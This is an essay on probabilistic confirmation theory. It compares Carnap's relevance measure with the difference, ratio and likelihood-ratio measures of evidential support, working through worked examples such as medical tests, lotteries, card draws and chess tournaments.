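The exception under entailment matters only when the hypothesis is already certain. Once someone has seen a black swan, seeing a second one still implies that black swans exist but can't make this more probable. The failure of special consistency, shown earlier with the two coin tosses, is also easy to accept in practice. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection, each of several incompatible viral diagnoses gains some support.

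Hempel rejected the converse consequence condition because, together with the entailment condition, it makes everything confirm everything. For any E and H, E implies "E or H", so by the entailment condition E confirms "E or H". H also implies "E or H", so by the converse consequence condition E confirms H. Popper's die example also shows that the condition is false for increase in firmness. Learning that the throw is even raises the probability of "more than three" from 1/2 to 2/3, but it refutes "five", which implies "more than three".

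Huber finds it uncharitable of Carnap to conclude that Hempel slipped from one concept to the other. In Huber's view, Hempel had firmness or something like it in mind for all the conditions he kept. The converse consequence condition expressed a different aim, finding informative hypotheses. Ruling out more possibilities makes a hypothesis more informative but less probable, so the two aims conflict, and Hempel chose probability.

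Huber's reading explains the list better, but it fits less well with how Hempel introduced the list. In a passage quoted by Salmon, Hempel describes evidence that neither confirms nor disconfirms a hypothesis as "neutral, or irrelevant". But evidence can be highly relevant to a hypothesis and still leave it below a threshold for firmness, as a positive broad test does for "ill" if the threshold is 0.8. So Carnap was probably right that Hempel began with relevance in mind, even if Huber is right about the view he eventually reached.

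### The exam results

Special consequence is the hardest to give up of the conditions that probability-raising violates. Gemes's *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation* illustrates this with a story in which June's daughters, Laura and Sophie, have taken the bar exam. June asks her secretary for the results, but he remembers only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved, because she takes this to confirm that both passed.

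She is right by the test. Suppose each daughter had an even chance of passing, independently of the other, so each of the four possible pairs of results had a probability of 1/4. The message rules out only the pair in which Laura failed and Sophie passed. The other three pairs remain equally probable, so the probability of "both passed" rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Sophie passed in only one of those three, so the probability of "Sophie passed" falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The message therefore confirms that both daughters passed but disconfirms that Sophie did. Carnap's measure gives 1/4 − 1/4 × 3/4 = 1/16 for "both passed" and 1/4 − 1/2 × 3/4 = −1/8 for "Sophie passed".

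This cannot happen with firmness. Whenever both daughters passed, Sophie passed, so "Sophie passed" is always at least as probable as "both passed".

Gemes thinks that confirmation loses much of its interest if it doesn't carry over to the parts of a hypothesis. We want evidence for general laws because the laws cover cases we haven't observed. Seeing that a raven named Abe is black raises the probability of "Abe is black and all other ravens are pink" simply because it establishes the first half, but it gives no reason to expect the other ravens to be pink.

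Gemes's remedy is *real confirmation*, which requires E to raise the probability of H and of every part of its content. It is difficult to define a part. Logicians usually count every consequence of H that isn't a tautology, but then real confirmation almost never occurs, because H always implies "H or not E", and E lowers the probability of that statement unless E makes H certain. Gemes therefore counts a consequence of H as a part only if H has no stronger consequence that uses only elementary statements already in that consequence. "Laura passed or Sophie failed" is not part of "both passed", because "Laura passed" is stronger and adds no elementary statement. "Sophie passed" is a part, and the secretary's message does not raise its probability, so the message does not really confirm that both passed.

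June did make a mistake, but explaining it doesn't require a new concept of confirmation. The message also raised the probability of "both failed" from 1/4 to 1/3. The expected number of passes was one before the call and is still one after it. June was wrong to be relieved because she considered only one of the hypotheses that the message had made more probable.

It also sometimes seems right that evidence supports a hypothesis without supporting everything that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of learning that one company in an unknown sector of the economy has increased its revenues. This is some evidence that every company in the sector has done so, because the whole sector may be expanding. But the company may instead have taken customers from a competitor, so the news can make it less likely that a particular rival grew. Suppose the sector has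 two companies, with a probability of 0.2 that both grew, 0.3 that only the first did, 0.3 that only the second did, and 0.2 that neither did. Learning that the first company grew raises the probability of "both grew" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of "the second grew" from 0.5 to 0.4.

Real confirmation is therefore more useful as a supplement to probability-raising than as a replacement for it. Gemes himself notes that evidence typically supports some parts of a broad theory and is irrelevant to others, and that we want to know which parts it supports. We can find out by checking whether the evidence raises the probability of each part separately.

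### Two confirmations that cancel

Combining two pieces of evidence can also affect support in unexpected ways. Salmon reproduces Carnap's example of a chess tournament in New York with ten players, each equally likely to win.

| | Local players | Out-of-town players |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Let H be the hypothesis that a man wins, with a prior of 1/2. Three of the five local players are men, so learning that a local player won raises the probability of H to 3/5. Three of the five juniors are men, so learning that a junior won also raises it to 3/5. But only one of the three local juniors is a man, so learning that the winner was both local and a junior lowers it to 1/3. Carnap's measure is 0.05 for each piece of evidence alone and −0.05 for the two together.

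Salmon imagines two scientists who each find support for the same hypothesis in their own laboratories. They cannot safely conclude that their joint results support it. He also describes the reverse case, in which one piece of evidence supports each of two hypotheses but counts against their conjunction. In principle, an observation could support one law of gravitation for pairs of bodies that include a star or planet and another for pairs of bodies on Earth, but count against the universal law.

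Scientists seldom derive a prediction from a hypothesis alone; they also need auxiliary assumptions, such as how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis and the assumptions can't all be true. Salmon uses another tournament to show that the failure can still raise the probability of each. Three of the ten players are local and three are juniors. The only local junior is a woman, and the five men include two local seniors and two juniors from out of town. Learning that a man won refutes "a local junior won" but raises the probability of both "a local player won" and "a junior won" from 3/10 to 2/5.

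Salmon points out that a failed prediction can raise the probabilities of both the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption only if the two were not both well established beforehand. After the failure they cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If both probabilities have risen, their sum was less than 1 before. For example, if the auxiliary assumption started at 0.99, the hypothesis must have started below 0.01 for both to rise.

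The original chess example is limited in a similar way. If two pieces of evidence each confirm H, and are independent of each other both among the cases where H is true and among the cases where it is false, then together they always confirm H more strongly than either does alone. The players do not meet this condition. Three fifths of the men are local and three fifths are juniors, so if the two traits were independent among men, 9/25 of the men would be both, but only 1/5 are. Among the women, the only two locals are also the only two juniors. Scientists who use different methods in separate laboratories have some reason to think that their errors are independent, which is part of why a second laboratory is useful.

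The chess example is also a problem for those who treat confirmation as high probability (firmness) rather than as an increase in probability. If the threshold for firmness is one half, "a man wins" is firm given that a local player won and firm given that a junior won, but not given both.

### Achinstein's lottery and medicine

In writings from 1978 onwards, Peter Achinstein argued that raising the probability of a hypothesis is neither sufficient nor necessary for being evidence for it. In one of his cases against sufficiency, Bill has one of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and John has 100. Someone destroys the other tickets before the draw. Bill's chance of winning rises from 1/1,000 to 1/101, but Achinstein denies that the destruction of the tickets is evidence that Bill won, since John is a hundred times as likely to be the winner. Similarly, an expert swimmer is slightly more likely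 to have drowned if they went for a swim, but hardly anyone would call the swim evidence of drowning.

The natural reply is that these facts are evidence but too weak to mention, and how convincing this is depends on the measure. D is about 0.009 for the lottery, which looks negligible, and r is smaller still because it multiplies D by the prior of the evidence. L, however, is about 10, slightly more than the 9 for a positive broad test, which raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 0.5. Someone who measures support by L therefore cannot call the lottery evidence weak without calling the test result weak too. They have to say instead that the lottery evidence is fairly strong, but that "Bill won" remains improbable because its prior probability was so low.

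Achinstein argues that evidence for a hypothesis need not raise its probability. In his example, a man takes a medicine that relieves his symptoms in 95 per cent of cases. Fifteen minutes later he takes a second one, which works in 90 per cent of cases but completely blocks the first. Taking the second medicine lowers the probability of relief from 0.95 to 0.9, but Achinstein still counts it as evidence that the symptoms will go away, because it is a good reason to expect relief.

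This verdict is less damaging than it looks, because the effect of the second medicine depends on the background knowledge K. The second medicine slightly lowers the probability of relief if K includes the first dose, but raises it greatly if K leaves the first dose out and the man would otherwise probably stay ill. "Evidence of relief" could reasonably refer to either comparison, or to firmness, which here is the 0.9 probability of relief.

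On Achinstein's own account, E is evidence for H only if H is more probable than not given E and there is probably an explanatory connection between them. Such a connection exists if H explains E, E explains H, or something else explains both. He adds the second requirement because high probability alone is too weak a requirement. In his example, a man's eating a certain breakfast cereal is not evidence that he won't become pregnant, although the probability that he won't, given that he eats it, is practically 1.

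Achinstein's account gives the answers he wants about the lottery, the swimmer and the medicine. But it implies that a positive broad test is not evidence of illness, since the posterior is only 0.5. Few doctors would accept that about a result that made the illness five times as probable. The account also seems to allow the reasoning that Dawes objected to. If guilt is probable enough beforehand, its probability can stay above one half whether or not the child reports abuse, and the psychiatrist's theory of frightened denial supplies an explanatory connection between guilt and the child's silence. Achinstein has described a good reason to believe something, but probability-raising is the better guide to what a new finding adds.

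### Whose probabilities

In the clinic and tournament examples, the table of counts and the fair chances determined which probabilities to use. Scientists rarely have such a table for a theory. Carnap hoped that logic would supply the missing probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* explains that the Bayesian theory now in favour came largely from replacing his logical probabilities with personal degrees of belief.

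If P stands only for someone's actual degrees of belief, then what counts as evidence depends on whose beliefs are used. Suppose a doctor is convinced, for no good reason, that the laboratory swaps its labels, so that "positive" usually means healthy. The doctor's degrees of belief can obey every law of probability and still make illness less probable given a positive result. We would like to say that the doctor is wrong about what the result is evidence for. But on this reading of P, the result is evidence of illness relative to our beliefs and evidence of health relative to the doctor's, and there is no further fact about what it supports for the doctor to get wrong.

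In *Subjective and Objective Confirmation*, Maher (1996) argues that subjective analyses of this kind cannot be repaired. He keeps the idea that E confirms H by raising its probability but makes confirmation objective, a change he describes as in some ways a return to Carnap. He adds new accounts of what evidence is and of how the meaning of a confirmation claim varies with context, and defends the resulting view against Achinstein.

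Maher's proposal fits the way people argue about evidence, since when they disagree about what it supports, they assume somebody is mistaken. But the objective probabilities are hard to find. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's shows that Carnap's attempt to construct them from the form of sentences alone failed. In one version, "blite" describes anything that is black if examined up to a certain future date and white otherwise. Every black raven examined so far fits "all ravens are blite" as well as it fits "all ravens are black", and the two sentences have the same form. So something other than form has to explain why we expect the next century's ravens to be black.

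Fitelson argues that Carnap's main aims do not require a theory of logical probability. Carnap wanted confirmation to guide how strongly a person should believe a hypothesis, and Fitelson proposes to connect it instead with how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. That makes the task easier, but someone still has to say which probabilities are appropriate in a given case. This question arises for r, D and L alike, because they all use the probability function P. The choice of P also matters for known evidence, because a fact someone is certain of has a probability of 1 in their own beliefs and so cannot raise the probability of anything.

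## Difference, ratio and likelihood-ratio measures

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how much E supports H, because there is more than one way to compare a posterior with a prior. The difference measure D subtracts the prior from the posterior, and the ratio measure, R = P(H|E) / P(H), divides the posterior by the prior. The likelihood-ratio measure, L = P(E|H) / P(E|¬H), equals the posterior odds of H divided by the prior odds.

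The odds of H are P(H) / P(¬H). Bayes's theorem, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives P(H|E) = P(H)P(E|H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for ¬H. Dividing the formula for H by the formula for ¬H cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H|E) / P(¬H|E) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|¬H)]

So the evidence multiplies the odds of H by L, just as it multiplies the probability of H by R. In the clinic, the odds of illness start at 1 to 9. A positive narrow result raises them to 9 to 1, and a positive broad result to 1 to 1.

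| Positive result | Probability of illness | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 | 81 |
| Broad test | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |

All three measures rank the narrow result first, whereas Carnap's r ranks the broad one first. For a fixed prior, D, R and L all increase with the posterior, so they satisfy the Final Probability principle and always agree on which of two findings supports a given hypothesis more. They can disagree only when the priors differ, usually because the hypotheses differ.

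### The case for each measure

D, which Carnap used in his 1962 preface, is the most literal reading of "increase in firmness". It also measures how much evidence changes the value of a bet. A ticket that pays £1,000 if the patient is ill is worth £100 before the broad test and £500 after a positive result, and the gain is D times £1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Huber among those who have argued for D. Fitelson (2002) reports in *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction* that John Earman and Roger Rosenkrantz both used it. Rosenkrantz admitted, however, that he knew of "no compelling considerations" for choosing between D and L.

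The best argument for R comes from Bayes's theorem, which makes R equal to P(E|H) / P(E). A positive broad result has a probability of 0.16 for a randomly chosen patient and 0.8 for an ill one, which is five times as high. R therefore measures how much better H predicts the evidence than we could without knowing whether H is true. This suits *likelihoodists*, such as the statistician Richard Royall, who hold that evidence favours one hypothesis over another only through their likelihoods. When we compare two hypotheses on the same evidence, P(E) is the same for both, so dividing one R value by the other leaves P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂). Two scientists can agree on that ratio even if they disagree about how probable each hypothesis was initially.

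L separates the evidence from the prior more fully. Suppose the broad test is used on the general population, where 1 per cent of people are ill, and is as accurate there as in the clinic. A positive result then raises the probability of illness from 0.01 to about 0.083. D falls from 0.4 to 0.073 and R rises from 5 to 8.3, but L is still 9. L depends only on the test's accuracy, so the maker could report it without knowing who would use the test.

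I. J. Good called the logarithm of L the *weight of evidence*. He had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, when the codebreakers scored clues in decibans. The score is ten times the base-10 logarithm of L, so a positive broad result scores about 9.5 decibans and a positive narrow one about 19. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the codebreakers could add up the scores of independent clues.

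Good also argued that any satisfactory measure of weight must be ordinally equivalent to L. He assumed that the weight of E depends only on P(E|H) and P(E|¬H), and that, for a given prior, more weight always means a higher posterior. If two pieces of evidence have the same L, they multiply the odds by the same number, so they lead from the same prior to the same posterior and must have the same weight. If one has a higher L, it leads to a higher posterior and must have more weight.

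The assumption about posteriors is the Final Probability principle again, which D and R also satisfy. The assumption about likelihoods excludes them, because calculating D or R from the two likelihoods also requires a prior. Someone who thinks the prior should affect the strength of support has no reason to accept this assumption.

### Cases that favour different measures

Philosophers have often tried to choose between the measures using numerical examples. In a case used by Elliott Sober and Fitelson, the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.00009 to 0.0009, so R is 10 for both. Many people would say that the evidence supports the first hypothesis far more strongly. D and L also rank the first hypothesis higher, though the gap is smaller on L.

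George Schlesinger's examples from 1995 support the opposite conclusion. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, quotes José Zalabardo's summary of them. In one, engineers believe that a type of aircraft has a 1 in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, then find a structural flaw that raises the chance to 1 in 100. In the other, soldiers about to land gliders behind enemy lines learn that odd weather has raised their risk of dying from 26 to 27 per cent. Schlesinger thought that the flaw supports the hypothesis of a crash much more strongly than the weather supports the hypothesis of a death. R and L are also higher for the aircraft, but D is slightly higher for the gliders.

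Roche then changes the second example. The soldier's risk now starts at 1 in 100, and extremely unsafe weather raises it to 99 in 100. It seems plausible that this weather supports the hypothesis of a death much more strongly than the flaw supports the hypothesis of a crash. This time D gives this ranking, and R and L reverse it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
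| Sober and Fitelson's first | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 10 | 91 |
| Sober and Fitelson's second | 0.00009 | 0.0009 | 0.00081 | 10 | 10 |
| The aircraft crashes | 0.000000001 | 0.01 | just under 0.01 | 10,000,000 | about 10,100,000 |
| The soldier dies, odd weather | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| The soldier dies, unsafe weather | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99 | 9,801 |

Examples like these risk begging the question. The reader is given two pairs of numbers and has to judge which step is bigger, but the answer depends on whether one subtracts or divides, which is the point in dispute. A defender of R can say that anyone who sees a big difference between Sober and Fitelson's two hypotheses has simply subtracted, and a defender of D can say that Schlesinger has simply divided.

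Firmness may also influence the judgement. In Sober and Fitelson's case, people may call one hypothesis better supported because it ends up probable while the other remains almost certainly false, rather than because of how much its probability rose. Firmness can't explain Schlesinger's verdict, since the glider hypothesis has the higher posterior. Perhaps the flaw seems more important because it overturns a belief that people had relied on. Yet each discovery adds almost exactly the same danger, one extra disaster in every hundred cases, so someone who wanted to know how much riskier boarding had become would need D.

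### One principle for each measure

General principles are more informative than single cases because they show what else one must accept along with each measure. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia states that if a measure depends only on the probabilities of H, of E and of both together, and satisfies the Final Probability principle, one further principle is enough to select D, R or L, up to ordinal equivalence.

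The principle for D is called *disjunction of alternative hypotheses*. We can weaken a hypothesis by adding an incompatible alternative, as when "viral illness" becomes "viral or bacterial illness". Under this principle, the evidence should support the weaker hypothesis more strongly than the original exactly when it raises the probability of the added alternative.

If the broad test is positive for all 60 of the clinic's viral patients and 20 of its 40 bacterial patients, a positive result raises the probability of a bacterial illness from 0.04 to 0.125. The principle therefore requires a positive result to support "ill" more than "viral illness", and only D meets this requirement.

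| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral illness | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.315 | 6.25 | 9.4 |
| Ill | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |

To see why the principle selects D, suppose that the added alternative has a probability of 0.2 both before and after the evidence. Adding it raises both the prior and the posterior by 0.2, and the principle requires the degree of support to stay the same. So a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 must count for as much as a rise from 0.3 to 0.7. A measure that assigns equal support in all such cases can depend only on the difference between the posterior and the prior.

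The *law of likelihood* selects R. It says that E supports one hypothesis more strongly than another exactly when E is more probable given the first than given the second. A positive broad result is certain if the patient has a viral illness but has a probability of only 0.8 if the patient is ill, so it should support "viral illness" more than "ill". If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the law requires equal support for both, and Bayes's theorem multiplies their priors by the same number. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 must therefore count for as much as one from 0.02 to 0.1, so only the ratio of posterior to prior can matter.

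The law of likelihood singles out R only in combination with Final Probability. Alan Hájek and James Joyce, in *Confirmation* (2008), point out that P(H|E) / P(H|¬E) also obeys the law. This measure violates Final Probability because it depends on how probable H is given that E is false.

The principle for L is *modularity*. If two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false, each must support H equally strongly whether or not we already have the other. The table shows what happens if a patient in the clinic tests positive on three tests that are each as accurate as the broad one and have independent errors.

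| Positive result | Probability of illness | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 | 9 |
| Second | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Third | 0.9 to 0.988 | 0.088 | 1.1 | 9 |

D is the same for the first two results only by coincidence. L must be the same for all three, because the earlier results change the prior odds but not the likelihoods. Modularity therefore prevents the measure from depending on the prior, and Good's argument then leads to L.

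A measure that satisfies the background conditions can satisfy at most one of the three principles. If we also require the support from two successive pieces of evidence to add up to their joint support, the exact formula is fixed. It is the difference itself for D and the logarithm of the ratio for R and L. For the three positive results, the values of D add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.088 = 0.888, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.988. The three values of L multiply to 729, so their logarithms add.

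Modularity seems the most useful of the three principles. The third test is no worse than the first, and a measure of the quality of evidence should reflect that. But a defender of D can reply that the third result contributes less, because the patient was already very probably ill. This reply is correct if "support" means a change in what we should believe. L doesn't diminish in this way, so it is a better measure of the quality of evidence than of its effect on belief.

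### Milne's "one true measure"

Peter Milne offered the best-known argument for R. In *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation* (1996), he lists five conditions that any measure should plausibly meet.

- The measure is positive, zero or negative according to whether E raises, preserves or lowers the probability of H.
- It depends only on the probabilities of logical combinations of E and H, given the background knowledge.
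- With P(E) fixed, support never falls as P(E|H) rises. With P(E|H) fixed, support never rises as P(E) rises.
- Suppose we already have E and then learn either F or G. The difference this choice makes to total support depends only on the support from E and the difference between what F and G each add to it. If the total support from E and F is zero, their separate contributions cancel.
- If two hypotheses make E equally probable, E supports them equally.

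He proves that only the logarithm of R meets all five. He first shows that the measure must be some function f of the ratio P(E|H) / P(E). The ratios for successive pieces of evidence multiply, and the fourth condition eventually leads to f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are logarithms.

In *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, Huber (2008) reaches a different conclusion by making a small change to Milne's five conditions. Milne's conditions compare the likelihood P(E|H) with P(E), which Huber replaces with P(E|¬H), the probability of the evidence if H is false. Essentially the same proof then shows that the logarithm of L is the only measure that meets all five rewritten conditions. L also meets Milne's first four conditions, and R meets the rewritten versions of those four, so the disagreement comes only from the last condition.

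That condition is part of the law of likelihood. Anyone who doubts that the law is a good guide to degrees of support will doubt the condition for the same reason, so Milne's proof is unlikely to change their mind. Huber concludes that the two arguments are best read as describing what R and L focus on, and that neither shows which measure we should use. This seems right, and it also applies to the three principles in the encyclopedia.

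Fitelson had objected that Milne's proof relies on unexplained assumptions of continuity, which a small, finite set of propositions might not satisfy. Huber replies that even a finite set of propositions can have infinitely many probability functions, and that a measure of confirmation is supposed to apply to all of them. He concedes that this does not fully justify Milne's assumption that the values of the measure fill an interval of real numbers.

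### The black card

The most common objection to R is that it gives the same value to every hypothesis that logically implies the evidence, however far the hypothesis goes beyond the evidence. If H implies E, then P(E|H) = 1, so R = 1 / P(E).

Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary pack of 52 and reports that it is black. The report is certain to be true if the card is a spade, and equally certain if it is the ace of spades.

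| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card is black | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| The card is a spade | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 |
| The card is the ace of spades | 1/52 | 1/26 | 0.019 | 2 | 2.04 |

According to R, the report supports "the ace of spades" as strongly as it supports "black", which it proves. A more specific report makes things worse. If we learn that the card is a spade, R is 4 for "the ace of spades" and still only 2 for "black". The report has established that the card is black and has left a 12 in 13 chance that it is not the ace, but R is twice as high for the ace. (L is infinite for "black" because P(E|¬H) is 0. Writers who want to avoid infinity can use [P(E|H) − P(E|¬H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|¬H)], a measure of Kemeny and Oppenheim's that is ordinally equivalent to L and has a maximum of 1.)

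R has a related problem with irrelevant claims tacked on to a hypothesis that predicts the evidence. The return of Halley's comet in 1758 supported Newton's theory of gravitation, and R assigns the same support to Newton's theory combined with Coulomb's law of electricity. Milne dismissed this puzzle as a "wretched shibboleth". Fitelson has some sympathy with him in cases of logical implication, but shows that the problem is wider. Let X be independent of H, of E and of the two together. Then P(H and X|E) = P(H|E)P(X) and P(H and X) = P(H)P(X), so P(X) cancels when we divide, and R is the same with or without X.

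The hypothesis that a patient is ill and that a coin tossed in another building landed heads rises in probability from 0.05 to 0.25 after a positive broad result. R is 5, the same as for "ill" alone, although the result provides no information about the coin. Adding the coin claim lowers D from 0.4 to 0.2 and L from 9 to about 6.3. Fitelson proves that adding an irrelevant claim X to H always lowers D and L when E supports H, as long as X is not already certain.

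A defender of R has a better reply than Milne's. "Spade" was 13 times as probable as "the ace of spades" before the report that the card is black, and it still is afterwards, so the report doesn't favour either hypothesis over the other. The ace's prior is already lower, so a measure that also gives it less support might be counting the same disadvantage twice.

This reply works for which hypothesis the evidence favours, but it is much less convincing for how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis on its own. "Black" and "the ace of spades" are not competitors, since both can be true, and after the report the first needs no further evidence while the second is still probably false. The August 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to R as a measure of confirmation, and goes on to discuss D, L and the relative-distance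 measure Z.

### From wheezing to likelihood ratios

Because R faces difficulties, the main choice is between D and L. Besides Good, the defenders of L include Fitelson, Ilho Park, Alexander Pruss and Olav Vassend. In 2009 Zalabardo argued for L with an example about asthma. Most people with asthma wheeze, and just as many have a dry cough. Very few people without asthma wheeze, but quite a few have a dry cough, so wheezing is better evidence of asthma than a dry cough is.

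D, R and L all give this result because they satisfy Final Probability. Zalabardo then extended the idea to different hypotheses. Suppose weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but produces more false positives. Zalabardo concluded that wheezing supports asthma more strongly than weight loss supports lung cancer, whatever the priors of the two diseases. L always gives this ordering, as long as the shared likelihood isn't zero, but R sometimes doesn't. Zalabardo had already used Schlesinger's aircraft example to reject D, so only L was left of the three.

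Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, accept the conclusion but find a tension between the two arguments for it. Schlesinger's argument appeals to the size of the relative increase in probability, but the extended asthma principle can favour the smaller relative increase. In their example, two findings both have a likelihood of 19/20.

| | False-positive rate | Prior | Posterior | R | L |
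|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finding | 1/40 | 2/3 | 76/77 | 1.48 | 38 |
| Second finding | 1/30 | 1/10 | 19/25 | 7.6 | 28.5 |

The second hypothesis has become more than seven times as probable and the first only about one and a half times as probable, yet Zalabardo's principle requires the first finding to give stronger support. In Roche's more extreme case, evidence that raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.99 to almost 1 has twice the L of evidence that raises another's from about 0.05 to almost 1.

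Glass and McCartney therefore replace the principle with a weaker one that applies only when the evidence is the same. If E is equally probable on two hypotheses, and less probable if the first is false than if the second is false, then E supports the first more strongly. They derive this from what Joyce calls the weak likelihood principle, which he considers essential to any Bayesian account of evidence. The new principle excludes R, because R does not use the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, and Z, because Z violates the principle when the evidence counts against the hypotheses. Together with Schlesinger's case and the Final Probability principle, it leaves only L among the measures they consider.

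The new principle is closely related to the objection about the black card. When E supports two hypotheses and is equally probable on each, P(E|¬H) is lower for the hypothesis with the higher prior. In these cases, the principle therefore implies that E supports the hypothesis with the higher prior more strongly, as with "spade" and "the ace of spades". A likelihoodist who thinks this counts the prior twice will reject the principle too. D satisfies the principle, so the argument against D still depends entirely on the comparison between the aircraft and the gliders. Roche's modified version has already made that comparison look unreliable.

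In a reply, *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, Roche first corrects a slip in the new principle. If the evidence is impossible on both hypotheses, L is 0 for both, which violates the principle, so it needs to require a likelihood above zero. His main objection is that L does not measure increase in probability. He considers four meanings of that phrase, since the increase might start from P(H) or from P(H|¬E), and its size might be absolute or relative to the largest possible increase.

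L fails on both absolute readings. It is infinite whenever evidence makes a hypothesis certain, whether the hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.01 or 0.99, although the increase in probability is far larger in the first case.

L initially does well on the relative reading that starts from P(H). But Roche thinks that support on this reading should be near its maximum only when E nearly implies H, and L can increase without limit while the posterior falls towards zero. In his example, L is 9,801 when the probability of H rises from 0.01 to 0.99, but more than 20,000 when it rises from about 0.0000004 to 0.01.

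The remaining reading measures the relative increase from P(H|¬E). Roche describes two cases in which the probability of H is 0.99 given E and 0.01 given ¬E. The increase is the same in both, but L is about 4,850 in the first, where the prior is 0.02, and 3,200 in the second, where it is 0.03.

A defender of L can answer much of this by measuring the increase in odds instead. On the log-odds scale, certainty is infinitely far from both 0.01 and 0.99, and the step from 0.0000004 to 0.01 is longer than the step from 0.01 to 0.99. Roche's objections assume that the relevant distances are those on the ordinary probability scale. That is a natural assumption about the phrase "increase in probability", but it doesn't show that the odds scale is wrong for measuring support.

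Roche's positive proposal is more persuasive. In his reply to Zalabardo, he suggests that L measures *partial discrimination*, meaning how well the evidence separates cases where H is true from cases where it is false. Suppose a test for one disease is positive for everyone who has it and for 1 in 20 of those who don't, while a test for another is positive for everyone who has it and for 1 in 10 of those who don't. The first test is better, even if the second disease is so much rarer that a positive result increases its probability by a larger factor. Zalabardo's principle makes sense for discrimination, since it compares the quality of the tests without using the priors.

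Hájek and Joyce also treat confirmation measures in general as complementary rather than competing notions of support. This seems plausible for D and L, which have different uses. A laboratory choosing between two tests needs L, because it doesn't know which patients will take them. A patient who wants to know how much a result has changed the chance of being ill needs D, and needs a prior to calculate it.

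## Should more probable evidence confirm more strongly?

A positive result on the narrow test raises the probability of illness to 0.9, while a positive result on the broad test raises it only to 0.5. Yet Carnap's r is four times as large for the broad result (0.064 against 0.016). D, R and L are all higher for the narrow result.

The difference comes from the prior of the evidence, P(E). Since r is P(E) times D, it is proportional to P(E) when the prior and posterior of H stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer improves the narrow test, so that it is positive for 72 ill patients and 8 healthy ones instead of 18 and 2.

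| Positive result | P(E) | Posterior | D | L | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 81 | 0.016 |
| Improved narrow test | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 81 | 0.064 |
| Broad test | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 | 0.064 |

The improvement makes no difference to someone who has just tested positive. The probability of illness rises from 0.1 to 0.9 either way, so D, R and L are unchanged. But r has quadrupled, because four times as many patients now test positive. It now has the same value as for a positive result on the broad test, which leaves illness no more likely than not.

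### The conflict with Final Probability

The Final Probability principle rules this out, because the narrow test and its improved version give illness the same posterior.

Fitelson proved in his 1999 paper on the plurality of measures that r violates the principle. In his counterexample, one piece of evidence gives a hypothesis a posterior of about 0.909 and another gives it about 0.893. The first should therefore confirm the hypothesis more, but r is 0.0186 for the first and 0.0465 for the second. Since D is larger for the first, the second must be more than 2.5 times as probable as the first.

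The two posteriors needn't be as close together as they are in Fitelson's example. When two findings both support H, r gives a higher score to the one that raises H's probability less whenever that finding is more probable by a large enough factor, as with the clinic's broad and narrow tests.

Crupi and colleagues prove that the principle rules out even a smaller separate role for P(E). Any measure that depends only on the probabilities of H, of E and of both together can be written in terms of R, P(H) and P(E). For any possible values of R and P(H), they then construct two pieces of evidence that share those values but have different priors. A measure that depended separately on P(E) would assign them different degrees of confirmation, which the principle forbids. The narrow test and its improved version are such a pair.

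The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle a "veritable cornerstone" of probabilistic confirmation. Fitelson goes further in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, writing that a slightly weaker version seems to be accepted by everyone who has worked on the subject, and he uses it to eliminate the last competitor to L. This overstates the historical agreement, since Carnap built a chapter around a measure that violates the principle, and the measures of Mortimer, Nozick and Christensen violate it too. Perhaps some of these writers never considered the principle, but their measures are a reason to ask for an argument for it rather than rely on agreement.

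There is a reasonably good argument that more probable evidence should not confirm more strongly. Suppose two patients each had a 0.1 probability of being ill, and one has since tested positive on the narrow test and the other on its improved version. Both are now ill with probability 0.9, so we should make the same bets and choose the same treatment for both. If we said that one of them had four times as much new evidence of illness, it would be hard to explain what difference the extra evidence had made.

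### When the measures can disagree

When we compare several hypotheses on the same evidence, P(E) is the same for all of them, so r and D rank them alike. For example, when someone reports that a card is black, r is 0.25 for "black", 0.125 for "spade" and about 0.01 for "the ace of spades". These are half the D values, because the report has a probability of 1/2. Like D, r therefore avoids the objection to R, which gave all three hypotheses the same support.

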